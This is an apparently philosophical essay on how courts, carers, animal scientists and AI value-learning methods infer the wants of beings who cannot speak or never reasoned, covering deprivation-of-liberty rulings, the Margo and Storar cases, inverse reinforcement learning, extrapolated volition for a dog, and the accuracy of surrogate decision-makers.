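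The interpreter can't appeal to what the woman with the hip wanted last month, but she shows other wants now. She pulls away from needles, but she also guards her hip, cries when staff move it, and tries to walk to the window. An interpreter could reasonably conclude that being rid of the pain matters more to her than avoiding the needle. But that involves weighing one part of her life against another, which is hard to distinguish from the wide version of best interests that Lady Hale described. The main difference may be what counts as a reason. If walking would be good for her but she had never shown any interest in it, the surgeon would have a reason to mention it only under best interests.

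### When contentment counts as consent

British judges have recently had to decide how much weight to give such evidence. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, nobody may lose their liberty without a proper legal procedure. In the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that people in care lose their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and aren't free to leave, even if they seem happy. "A gilded cage is still a cage," Lady Hale wrote. Their confinement then required safeguards. *Rule of law* (Walker, 2026) lists these as two independent assessors, a representative and a way to challenge the arrangement in court. England had about 13,000 cases in the year before the ruling and ten times as many the year after. By 2024–25 there were 364,900 applications.

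Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to change the official guidance so that people without capacity could consent to their confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General asked the UK Supreme Court whether this would be lawful. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, decided on 2 June 2026, seven judges unanimously ruled that it would be, and overruled *Cheshire West*. To consent, a person only has to be aware enough of her living arrangements to know whether she is happy with them, and be able to communicate this. She doesn't have to weigh up alternatives. But if there is serious doubt about her attitude, nobody may infer that she consents.

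The judges applied this to two sisters from the 2014 case, known as MIG and MEG. MIG lived with a carer in an ordinary home and was happy there, so they held that she had consented. MEG lived in a small residential home, took tranquillisers and had outbursts, and staff sometimes physically restrained her. According to *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026), the judges still found that she was happy enough to have consented, because she showed no wish to leave and the drugs didn't seem to stop her forming a view. Somebody who knew her well might have read the outbursts differently.

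Three charities, the National Autistic Society, Mencap and Mind, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The ruling gives disabled people's own feelings more legal force, but it also means that a person's apparent contentment can remove the independent check she would have had under the old rule. Oliver Lewis, the charities' barrister, told Walker that staff might misread people who don't speak, and that a person who depends on her carers may be afraid to show what she wants. The judges replied that it was arbitrary to disregard everybody's feelings because some people's are hard to read.

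Both sides have a point, and the government's guidance tries to accommodate them. *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) lists trying to leave and pushing staff away among the signs of objection, and warns that compliance isn't automatically consent. It tells assessors to look for sedation, fear and perceived pressure, and to visit several times if needed. This caution makes sense because missing an objection can do more harm than seeing one that isn't there. If staff take a bad mood for an objection, an assessor makes an unnecessary visit, but if they take fear for contentment, the person may lose the one outsider who would have noticed. An AI that reads behaviour should likewise need much more evidence to conclude that somebody agrees than that she objects.

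The ruling does little for people who can't express any attitude, even physically. Kelly and colleagues report that, in the judges' view, such a person isn't being deprived of liberty, since nobody is acting against her will. In some cases the view of someone who decides in her best interests may stand in for her own. So the third view replaces the fourth when there is no evidence of what the person wants. The ruling also concerns where people live, so the woman's happiness in her care home wouldn't count as consent to a hip operation.

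### Earlier wishes against present ones

The best-known example of a conflict between an advance directive and present wants is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described in 1991. She enjoyed her mystery novels, though her place in the book changed from day to day, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia. He asked what doctors should do if she then caught pneumonia.

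Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished between experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences, and critical interests, which are interests in living a life one considers good. He argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Margo can no longer do this, so respecting her autonomy means following what she decided when she could. He also thought her critical interests survive her ability to think about them, much as a promise to a dying friend still binds us after he loses consciousness. Dworkin allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat Margo as she now wishes, but held that doing so would violate her autonomy.

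The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). People who sign such documents often know little about dementia and may imagine it as worse than it turns out to be. Unlike a competent patient, Margo can't change her mind when she learns more. Dresser also doubted that everyone cares as much as Dworkin supposed about giving life a coherent shape, since many people take it a day at a time. The person who would die of pneumonia is the Margo who now enjoys her sandwiches, and Dresser thought her present experience should count for more than a plan she no longer remembers.

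The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejected a premise that both sides could share, that someone like Margo has only pleasures left. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argued that people can go on valuing things long after they lose their grasp of their lives as a whole. To value something is to think it worth wanting, so that you would regard losing interest in it as a mistake. One of her examples is Dr B, a retired scientist with Alzheimer's disease who cared about helping a psychologist with a research project and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". He couldn't have organised the project himself, but he could still tell work that mattered from passing the time. Jaworska thought others should help such people live by the values they still have, even when these differ from their old ones.

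Jaworska's account gives a representative more to look for than smiles. A man who enjoys the games may still mind being treated as someone with nothing to contribute. Noticing this takes conversation or long acquaintance. A system that only scored his mood from video would probably miss it and recommend more games.

The UN committee's standard doesn't settle Margo's case. The general comment supports advance planning and says that others should follow such plans when a person can no longer communicate her wishes, but Margo still communicates hers very well. Her will, read from everything she has expressed, includes both her earlier document and her present enjoyment of the sandwiches.

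Dworkin's argument against following present wants does not apply to a being that never had earlier values. For the woman with the hip, the main consideration to weigh against what she wants now is how she will feel later.

### What an animal will work for

Animal welfare scientists have spent decades measuring what animals approach and avoid. The simplest method is a choice test, in which the animal can go to either of two places. Such tests can correct reasonable human guesses. In 1965 a British government committee recommended against keeping hens on fine hexagonal wire because it looked uncomfortable. When Barry Hughes and Arthur Black let hens choose in 1973, the birds preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh that the committee had recommended.

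However, a being's choices can mislead. In the 1970s, the biologist Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens used to the run chose it immediately. Hens that had always lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but switched to the run after some experience of it. Their first choices reflected what was familiar to them, so an AI that learned only from those choices would have kept them in cages.

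A choice test also doesn't show how much the animal cares. You may prefer tea to coffee without minding much which you get. So researchers make the animal work for what it gets, usually by pressing a lever or pushing a weighted door, and then increase the effort required. If a hen keeps pushing through a door to reach food as the door gets heavier, but soon gives up when the door leads to a perch, food matters more to her. Economists would say her demand for food is less elastic.

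Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough used this method in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001). Sixteen mink could leave their home cages for any of seven compartments, including a water pool, a raised platform, a second nest, toys and an empty space. The researchers added weights of up to 1.25 kilograms to the doors. The mink worked hardest to reach the pool, although farmers had bred mink in captivity for some 70 generations. When the researchers shut them out of the pool for a day, the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose about as much as when they went without food.

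This is impressive evidence that farmed mink want to swim, and it didn't require anybody to imagine being a mink. But the experimenters chose what to put in the seven compartments, so the experiment couldn't show whether the mink wanted anything else. Animals will also work for things that harm them later, such as too much food. A hospital could use the method to measure how much effort the woman makes to get to her sister or away from a nurse, but it couldn't let her try life after surgery before the operation.

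Preference tests treat the animal as if it chooses alone. *Zoopolis* (2011), by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, starts instead from relationships. It borrows from disability theorists the idea of dependent agency, which is that a being can have its own idea of a good life and act on it, but only with the help of others who know it well enough to understand what it expresses. For example, a dog's owner may know that it stands in the hallway when it wants the long walk by the river, which a stranger couldn't tell. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that domesticated animals can take part in a shared society in this way, and that we should treat them as fellow citizens, not merely as beings to protect.

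The idea fits the woman and her sister well. It also explains why a new assessor, or a new AI, could make the woman less able to express herself, since much of her ability to communicate depends on people who have learned her habits. This is risky because the same people control what she can do. A dog whose owner dislikes the river may stop standing in the hallway. A battery hen in a shed with tens of thousands of others has nobody who knows her.

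### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists call much of this inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning for characterizing animal behavior*, applied the method to mice exploring a branching maze with 127 locations, and inferred which places the mice found rewarding and how this changed over time.

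Gabriel's warning that many reward functions fit any given behaviour applies to mice too. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that any behaviour is consistent with caring about nothing, since every action would then be equally good. To learn anything useful about what a mouse wants, the researcher has to assume something about how well it pursues its goals.

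The formula that Jeon and colleagues use shows why. With only two options, pulling away and holding still, it becomes

P(pull away) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · d))

where d is how much better pulling away is by the woman's own standards, and β is her reliability, as before. Suppose she pulls away from needles nine times in ten. Then β · d must be about 2.2, and the AI can learn nothing more from this behaviour alone. Several stories fit it perfectly:

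| Assumed reliability (β) | Inferred preference (d) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | She fairly reliably avoids something she moderately dislikes |
| 0.1 | 22 | She is erratic, and hates needles intensely |
| −1 | −2.2 | She wants the needle and systematically does the opposite |

The data don't exclude the explanation in the last row. We reject it because we already have opinions about people and needles. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an AI can't, in general, find the right explanation by preferring simple ones, because absurd explanations can be about as simple as the true one.

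The assumption about mistakes could decide whether the AI recommends the hip operation. If it treats the woman's flinching as a good guide to her interests over her whole life, it will recommend against surgery. If it assumes that she gives too much weight to the next minute, as most of us do at the dentist's, it may recommend surgery on the same evidence.

Some of her mistakes show in her own behaviour. If she reaches for a cup, tastes the drink and spits it out, the reaching was a mistake by her own standards. Dawkins's hens corrected themselves in a similar way when they got used to the run. An AI could learn from many such episodes how far to trust a first reaction, but only for things she can try, such as drinks and rooms.

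### When the interpreter is the author

The most disturbing evidence about interpreters comes from facilitated communication. In this method, which spread in the early 1990s, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who can't speak while that person points to letters on a keyboard. People whom doctors had judged profoundly disabled seemed to produce fluent sentences and even poetry. Parents were overjoyed, but some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse.

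Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson and colleagues tested the method in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), with twelve autistic people and nine helpers at a centre in New York State. They showed the disabled person a picture and asked him to type what it was. In some trials the helper saw the same picture, in some a different one and in some none. If the disabled person saw a shoe, his helper saw a cup and the typed answer was "cup", the answer came from the helper. In 180 trials the disabled people never correctly named a picture that only they had seen. When a typed answer matched a picture, it was one the helper had seen. Other controlled tests had the same result.

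Most helpers were sincere and didn't know they were guiding the hand, which should worry anyone who speaks for another being. The woman's sister may be certain that a particular sigh means "enough", and she may be right, but her certainty isn't evidence. An AI trained on her notes could repeat her mistakes, and an accuracy score could make them look reliable. The New York test suggests separating what the interpreter knows from what the being knows. The woman's carers could film her reactions to two rooms, then ask someone who can't see which room she is in whether she looks at ease.

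### When the being can't show anything

People can also make the opposite mistake and miss a mind that is there. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* on a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive for five months after a road accident and whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. The researchers put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then walking through the rooms of her house. Each request produced activity in the same brain areas as in healthy volunteers imagining the same thing. She could understand instructions and choose to follow them, though nobody could have learned this by watching her at her bedside.

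Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, gave similar tasks to 353 adults with brain injuries and measured their brain activity with scanners, scalp electrodes or both. Of the 241 who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60, or one in four, had brain activity showing that they were following the commands. The test detected only 43 of the 112 patients who visibly responded to commands, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is not conscious.

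Following what such patients show would mean ignoring them. Their wants may be as definite as anyone's, but their injuries have cut the connection between wanting and doing that Wilcox's argument relies on. The UK judges said that nobody can be acting against the will of people who can't express any attitude, and these findings make that claim riskier. But the studies concern people who could once understand speech. The woman with the hip wouldn't imagine tennis if a doctor asked her to, and that wouldn't show whether she was aware.

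### What AI can add

AI might help people tell how beings who cannot speak are feeling. In 2025 Romain Lefèvre, Elodie Briefer and colleagues trained a program on thousands of calls from seven kinds of hoofed animal, including pigs, cows, goats and horses. It sorted the calls into positive and negative with 89 percent accuracy, using features such as length and pitch. A farmer could use a tool like this to notice at night that something is wrong in the pig shed. However, the researchers had labelled each call by its circumstances, such as isolation or the approach of food. The accuracy figure therefore measures how often the program agrees with people about which situations the animals like or dislike, and if people are wrong about a situation, the program will learn their error.

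Other programs don't need such labels. Google's DolphinGemma (2025) learned from recordings of wild Atlantic spotted dolphins to predict which sound is likely to come next, much as a language model predicts words. This can reveal patterns that human listeners miss. But a program can predict a whistle without revealing what it means. To find that out, researchers still have to connect the whistle with something dolphins do.

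One way to test what an animal's sound means is to play it back. Laela Sayigh and colleagues (2025) identified whistles that many dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida, share, and played some of them to wild dolphins while a drone filmed from above. Early results suggested that the dolphins tended to move away from one type, as they might from an alarm. The dolphins' reactions can prove the researchers wrong, just as the disabled people in the New York experiment could prove their helpers wrong. If a program translates a pig's grunt as "I want to go outside", the translation should face the same sort of test, most obviously by opening the door to see whether the pig goes out.

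## Is there an answer to what a being that never reasoned would choose?

A pig that walks out through an open door shows that it wants to go outside. The second view depends on what a being would choose if it could reason, and no such test can show that. Judges in Massachusetts tried to work it out for Joseph Saikewicz, but four years later New York's highest court refused to consider the question for John Storar.

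### John Storar and Brother Fox

Storar was 52, had a mental age of about eighteen months, and had lived in a state institution since he was five. His mother, a widow of 77, visited almost every day. He had bladder cancer that had spread to his lungs, and doctors expected him to live another three to six months. He was also losing blood, so the staff gave him two units every eight to fifteen days. After a transfusion he had the energy to feed himself, take walks, run about and steal cigarette butts, which he tried to eat. But he disliked the transfusions. The staff sedated him beforehand, and towards the end they had to tie down his arm so he couldn't pull out the needle.

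In June 1980 his mother asked them to stop the transfusions. She told the trial judge that she only wanted her son to be comfortable. Nobody had explained to her what would happen without the blood, and she couldn't say whether he wanted to live. But she had seen him try to avoid the transfusions and believed he would want them to end. The judge thought she was the person best placed to know, and an appeal court agreed.

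In *Eichner v. Dillon*, Wachtler (1981) explained why the majority overruled the lower courts, although Storar had died by then. He called it unrealistic to try to determine what Storar would want if he were competent. An expert witness had said it was like asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The court instead treated Storar as an infant. In New York, parents may choose among reasonable treatments for a child but may not refuse one that would save the child's life. Another expert had compared the transfusions to food, since neither would cure the cancer but both would keep him from dying of something else first. So the court concluded that the institution should have been allowed to continue the transfusions.

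Judge Jones would have let the transfusions stop. He relied on the trial judge's findings that they did nothing for Storar's pain, that they caused clotting that made urinating more painful, and that his mother came closer than anyone to feeling what he felt. I think the majority was too quick to infer that a dying man of 52 should get whatever a court would order for a sick child. The remark about snow shows at most that we can't ask what a competent Storar would want.

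The same opinion dealt with Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order whose heart stopped during a hernia operation, leaving him on a respirator in a permanent vegetative state. In 1976, during discussions of Karen Quinlan's case, he had said that he wanted none of this "extraordinary business" for himself. He said so again a couple of months before the operation. The court found this evidence clear and convincing and upheld the permission to remove the respirator, though he too had died by then.

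Fox had considered this very treatment for this condition and refused it, so the judges only had to find out what he had decided, not imagine a choice for him. The two cases therefore differed in more than the amount of evidence. The judges left open whether anyone else could refuse treatment for a patient who had said nothing, so they avoided the question of what either man would have chosen.

### Missing evidence, or no answer?

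If it snowed all summer, you could know everything about the weather and the calendar and still not know whether to call it winter. We use the word for months that are cold and fall at a particular time of year, and we have never had to decide whether it applies to months that meet only one of those conditions.

The expert's comparison suggests that even all the facts about Storar might not determine what he would have chosen. That would be a worse problem than a lack of evidence, which a sufficiently good brain scan or a sufficiently clever AI might supply. People usually take the problem with substituted judgment to be a lack of evidence. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, reports that almost everyone who hears of the standard for the first time asks how anybody could know what the patient would have decided. Some ethicists describe patients who were never competent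 as cases where the evidence is completely absent.

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the standard is indeterminate even for ordinary patients, because it doesn't specify how competent we should imagine them to be, or what beliefs, values and mood they should have. We could imagine a patient as she was when she was last competent, or when her judgment was at its best. We could also ask what would be in character for her, or what she would decide with better information and judgment than she ever had. For Brother Fox, all of these would probably give the same answer. Storar was never competent, so the first two don't apply to him. Asking what would be in character tells us only that he liked running and hated needles. The remaining option is to imagine him with better judgment than he had, and then somebody has to decide how much better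 and in what ways.

We also can't just ask what would have happened if John Storar had been competent. He would probably not have grown up in an institution, and he might have had a job and a wife, and seen a doctor sooner. Broström thinks a few clarifications can deal with such puzzles. One could indeed tell the surrogate to imagine that Storar still has cancer and that only his mind is different, but nobody has described what that mind would be like.

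The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. To choose for or against the transfusions, the imagined Storar has to weigh some weeks of life against the needles.
2. To weigh them he needs some attitude to dying and to next month, and the real Storar had none.
3. If we give him those attitudes, we could pick many different sets that fit everything true of the real man. They lead to different choices, so the choice tells us about the man we made up.
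4. If we give him nothing, he can't choose.
5. Therefore there is no fact about what Storar would choose.

A defender would dispute the claim that Storar needs new attitudes, since a person can learn how to get what he wants without coming to want something else. Storar wanted to run about, and with better understanding he could have seen that the transfusions let him do that.

Whether a want like that is enough to reason from depends on what makes an action reasonable. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy it or think any good will come of it. His urge may explain why he does it, but it doesn't make it reasonable. Quinn thought the man lacked a belief that he was aiming at something good. The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks he lacks feeling. If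 Quinn is right, the imagined Storar needs beliefs about what is good, and the real one had none to give him. If Smithies is right, Storar's delight in running and dread of the needle are already reasons.

Mogensen thinks that either beliefs or feelings are enough, and I find that more plausible than requiring beliefs. So I grant the defender that Storar had reasons. But he had no view about how to rank them when they conflicted, and the transfusions made them conflict.

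The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* puts the boundary in a similar place. A child, or an adult with a mild intellectual disability, may be unable to follow a complicated medical decision but still care deeply about dancing or particular people. Such a person has the "starting points" of a decision, from which a surrogate can reconstruct a good deal of her point of view. For an infant, or somebody with much more severe brain damage, the entry holds that the idea of reconstructing a point of view doesn't coherently apply. The woman with the bad hip, who cares about her music and her sister, is somewhere in between. Starting points don't settle everything, because a person may value something without ever realising that it would wreck the other things she values.

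### Three versions of an old dog

Suppose an old dog has a tumour. If his owner takes him home, he'll have ninety good days, and then a vet will put him down painlessly. If he has surgery, he'll have fourteen miserable days and then three hundred good ones. What would he choose?

We can add the three parts of extrapolation that Arbital lists, knowledge, reasoning and self-understanding, one at a time.

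We could first give a dog knowledge alone, in a form he can use, so that he remembers the fortnight after surgery and the months after that as vividly as if he had lived them. He would recognise the clinic and plant his feet at the door. If you reminded him of the walks instead, he would wag his tail. He would react to each part of the plan as it came to mind, but he couldn't put the parts together and compare the whole with going home.

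If the dog had human-level reasoning but kept his tastes, he could plan for next spring, and he would still want dinner, his owner and interesting smells. If a good day counts as +1 and a miserable day as −5, surgery scores 300 − 70 = 230 and going home scores 90, so he would ask for the surgery.

That sum counts a day next winter as much as today, but dogs seem to be impatient. Suppose each day counts for 1 percent less than the day before. Surgery then scores about 17 and going home about 60, so he refuses surgery. Whether we should accept his refusal depends on whether his impatience is one of his tastes, which we were going to leave alone, or an error in his reasoning, which we were going to correct. We can't learn which it is from anything about the dog. A woman who spends her savings too fast may wish she were more patient, in which case we know to treat her impatience as an error.

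In the final case, the uplifted dog also understands himself and can think about the operation for as long as he likes. He knows that he is a pet, that he is going to die, and that the operation will cost his owner a month's wages. He might want the extra time to learn about the world, or he might refuse so that his owner can keep the money. He might also find a life of dinners and smells rather pointless and see no reason to have three hundred more days of it. His answer depends on the sort of mind that people chose to give him.

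For the same dog with the same tumour, different methods give different answers. Even a single method gives different answers depending on details that facts about the dog don't determine.

### Do humans escape?

Moret defends the squirrel by pointing out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and the same defence applies to the dog. Philosophers had found the problem in the human case long before Moret, while discussing the theory that what is good for you is whatever you would want, or would advise yourself to want, if you were fully informed.

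David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asked how your ideal adviser could learn enough to compare all the lives you might lead, since reading about a life isn't the same as knowing what it is like to live it. An adviser who has tried every life can't experience being an Amish farmer who has never thought of living any other way, because not having thought of it is part of the experience. If she tries the lives in turn, the earlier ones affect how the later ones seem to her. We could wipe her memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end, but the person who then remembers them all might not have a single settled opinion. Sobel also worried that she might see your life as you would see your own after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead.

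Connie Rosati made a related point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Taking in so much information would change a person. Appreciating a monk's life from the inside requires a different temperament from appreciating a gambler's, and it isn't obvious that one person could have both. Even if someone could, you might reasonably ask why you should follow that person's advice.

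I think these objections refute the idea that every question about a human life has one fully informed answer, but they don't show that humans and dogs are in the same position. A person has opinions about how she would like to change, so she can reject some extrapolations of herself as no improvement, while the old dog can't object to any version of himself. A person can also recognise a good answer when somebody explains it to her. Yudkowsky's Fred, who asked for the wrong box, will agree at once when he hears where the diamond is.

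A commenter on Arbital's page suggests a repair that seems sensible for humans but doesn't work for a dog. The ideal adviser would have only the knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time and resources. She would then see the original as misinformed, not hopeless, and wouldn't recommend death. But no amount of time and resources would teach a dog to reason about next spring, so the best adviser he could have under this rule is the well-informed dog at the clinic door, who can't compare the two plans.

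Dogs do have answers to some hypothetical questions. A dog who runs to the left bowl because he doesn't know the meat is in the right one would go right if he knew, and we can say so without imagining him able to reason about his values. A person, meanwhile, may have no answer to the question of what she would want after a thousand years of thought. Whether a hypothetical question has an answer seems to depend less on the being's species than on how close the question is to what the being already cares about. It takes almost no extrapolation to say that Storar wanted his mother beside him during a transfusion, but a great deal to say whether he would have thought three more months were worth the needles.

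### Staying the same being

Another part of the objection is that the reasoning version would be somebody else. Moret replies that gradual enhancement can preserve identity, drawing on two kinds of theory about survival. On the first, you are a living organism and survive as long as your metabolism keeps going, however clever you become; on the second, you are a psychological being and survive as long as your mind has enough continuity.

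This may well be right about a real dog who slowly became more intelligent while his body stayed alive. It applies less clearly to SCEV, where the AI changes only a model. A model has no metabolism, so if the dog is an organism, the model is not the dog. Moret can answer that it doesn't need to be, because we consult the model to learn about the dog, much as engineers test a model bridge to learn about the real one.

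The more serious difficulty is that the same being can have many different futures. A baby girl can grow up to be a nun or a bookmaker, and she would be the same person either way. The old dog could likewise survive his uplift and become either the one who wants the surgery or the one who finds dinners pointless. Moret has answered the objection that the chooser must be a different being from the dog, but there could still be many possible choosers with an equal claim to be him.

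An infant will probably grow up into one actual person. Broström mentions a possible standard on which the surrogate should make the decision that the patient will later ratify, though he knows of nobody who has seriously worked it out. It wouldn't help Storar or the dog, because neither could ever ratify a decision.

### What every version agrees on

All the versions of the dog would want painkillers. A defender can argue from this that even if most of what an extrapolated dog would want is indeterminate, some of its wants may be the same however you extrapolate, and an AI could act on those. The wish to escape unbearable suffering, which Moret also relies on in his answer about predators, is a good candidate. CEV already treats disagreements between people this way, and one could apply the same rule to the different extrapolations of a single being.

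Arbital discusses a man with circular pizza preferences: he prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help him is to work out what he would ask for once he understood that his preferences were circular. But if his answer would vary wildly with how someone explained this to him, Arbital suggests falling back on something simpler, such as giving him the slice he would enjoy most or letting him choose for himself. The old dog's answer also varies wildly. If we follow the same advice, we stop extrapolating and ask what the dog enjoys (the third view) or what he shows that he wants (the fourth).

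Agreement about pain is enough for much of Moret's purpose, which is to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. For that, the AI doesn't need to know whether a squirrel would take up music. Agreement about pain helps much less with a single patient. The transfusions caused Storar pain and fear, but without them he was exhausted. The woman with the bad hip would want less pain on any extrapolation, but the operation trades severe pain this month for milder pain over years, and as we have seen, a small change in patience can change whether she would accept that trade. Other goals can also outweigh an aversion to pain. People run marathons, and an uplifted being might accept a lot of pain for a goal that the original never had.

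We also didn't need extrapolation to find out that the dog would want painkillers. Anyone who has heard a dog yelp knows it.

### What obeying the choice would respect

If an AI somehow found a definite answer, would that be a reason to follow it? Courts have said yes because they respect a patient's autonomy, her authority over her own life. Mogensen explains that Quinn divided morality into two parts. The morality of respect limits what we may do to rational agents, because they have the authority to direct their own lives even when they do it badly. The morality of humanity, in the sense of being humane, is about making lives go well, and it covers animals too. Many animals probably come under the morality of humanity alone.

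The distinction makes it hard to justify obeying an imagined choice. If the reasoning dog chooses what is best for the real dog, we could have got the same result by looking after the real dog's welfare. If he chooses badly, say by refusing surgery out of stubbornness, it's unclear why we should go along with him. A surgeon must respect a stubborn woman's refusal because it is her life, but here the refusal comes from an imagined dog, and the real dog never refused anything.

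One could reply that the imagined choice is evidence of what is good for the real dog. This is a reasonable view, especially for people who think a good life is one in which you get what you would want if you were informed. But it treats extrapolation as a way of measuring welfare, so we should use it only when it is more accurate than the alternatives. Moret's main argument is of this kind, since he defends SCEV chiefly as a way to prevent suffering.

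It is also unclear whether the uplifted dog would have the authority of a rational agent, even if he existed. Mogensen sets out conditions that would together be enough to make someone autonomous. One is that nobody fixed her values by bypassing her control of her own mind. The uplifted dog got many of his values from whoever designed the uplift. Mogensen doesn't claim that every autonomous agent must meet this condition, so the dog could fail it and still be autonomous, but I would still want to know why the designer's choices should count as the dog's.

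Some writers doubt that substituted judgment protects autonomy even in patients who were once competent. People are usually allowed to decide for themselves because deciding develops their ability to decide, they enjoy being in charge, they are usually the best judges of their own interests, free choice may be valuable in itself, and they can be held to account for what they choose. In *Extending autonomy by substituting judgment*, Broström and Johansson (2007) argue that these reasons either don't apply to a choice that nobody made or need a separate argument to show that they do. For example, when a surrogate works out what Storar would have said, Storar gets no practice at deciding and no pleasure from being in charge.

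In *Substituted Judgment* (2008), Alexia Torke, Caleb Alexander and John Lantos reached a similar conclusion from evidence about patients. People's preferences about treatment change over time, relatives often guess them wrongly, and many patients want their families to consider other things too. The three recommended basing decisions instead on the patient's best interests, within limits set by the community's norms, and on the patient's dignity and individual story. Their evidence comes from people who could say what they wanted, and if the appeal to autonomy is weak for them, it can hardly be stronger for someone who never could.

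The legal scholar Nancy Rhoden went further, arguing that it makes little sense to give someone a right to choose if she has no capacity to choose, and then have another person exercise it for her. If a social worker takes a profoundly disabled woman to some church, the woman hasn't exercised her freedom of religion. Rhoden thought the surrogate should just make the best decision she could. *The Incompetent Developmentally Disabled Person's Right of Self-Determination* (1989) accepts that conclusion and calls substituted judgment a legal fiction for people who have been incompetent from birth. But it warns that denying them the right altogether would be dangerous, because disabled people have made much of their progress by claiming the same rights as everyone else.

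That is a fair worry, but the article then says the surrogate's decision must match a choice the person would make herself, as long as the benefits outweigh the burdens. This brings back the fiction. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* points out that if best interests had to match what the person would have chosen, the standard would become substituted judgment. It seems better to keep the right and describe it differently. Storar could have a right that somebody take his side, consider his fear of the needle as well as his love of running, and answer to a court for the result, without anyone pretending that he had decided.

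Broström offers a gentler explanation of why people still ask the question. When a wife asks what her unconscious husband would have wanted, she may just be continuing to treat him as someone with his own point of view. A stranger who asks it is showing him respect. On this account, asking matters more than getting the answer right, and a sincere mistake does the patient no harm in itself. I find this convincing as a description of Storar's mother, who had spent decades learning what he liked. But the patient also has to live with the decision, and a man who can't understand why his arm is tied down won't know that it was done out of respect for him.

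## How accurately people and AI predict another's choices

Nobody could have checked whether Storar's mother was right about what he would want. For patients who once had capacity, researchers can come closer to checking such judgments by asking relatives to predict the patients' choices while the patients can still answer for themselves. Relatives have done poorly enough on these tests that several ethicists want a computer to help relatives make these predictions.

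### The standard test

Researchers recruit patients along with the people who would decide for them, give both the same imaginary scenarios, and question them separately. The patient says what she would want, the surrogate predicts her answer, and the researchers count how often the two match. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) quote a typical scenario in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* A stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The question is whether the staff should try to revive her if her heart stops.

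*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would have picked, and having already talked about treatment didn't help. Doctors did worse than relatives.

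Later studies have produced similar numbers. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, most of which tested surrogates' predictions. Agreement ranged from 33 to 100 percent with a median of 71, and half of the results fell between 64 and 75. The evidence on whether talking beforehand helps was mixed. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, a detailed conversation was associated with 89 percent higher odds of a correct prediction, but a 2009 study of 2,750 pairs found no such benefit. According to *I Wish I Knew*, conversations seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Surrogates who have had these conversations may therefore feel more confident without being right more often.

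Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End-of-Life Medical Decision-Making*, reviewed 25 studies and agreed that surrogates predict poorly, but warned that the research was uneven in quality and that the results might not generalise. One worry is that the scenarios are imaginary. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real hospitals, where they are frightened and must take in complicated medical facts. They might also do better there, since they would know the actual diagnosis and could ask other relatives.

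### Answering for oneself

Relatives who guess wrong often give an answer close to the one they would choose for themselves. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* describes experiments in which people predicted that others would take about the same risks as they would themselves. When they had to decide for someone else, however, they were more cautious and leaned towards the option most likely to keep the patient alive. A husband might correctly predict that his wife would rather risk an earlier death than live with the complications of a treatment, and then choose the treatment for her anyway. The standard test would count him as accurate because it measures only his prediction.

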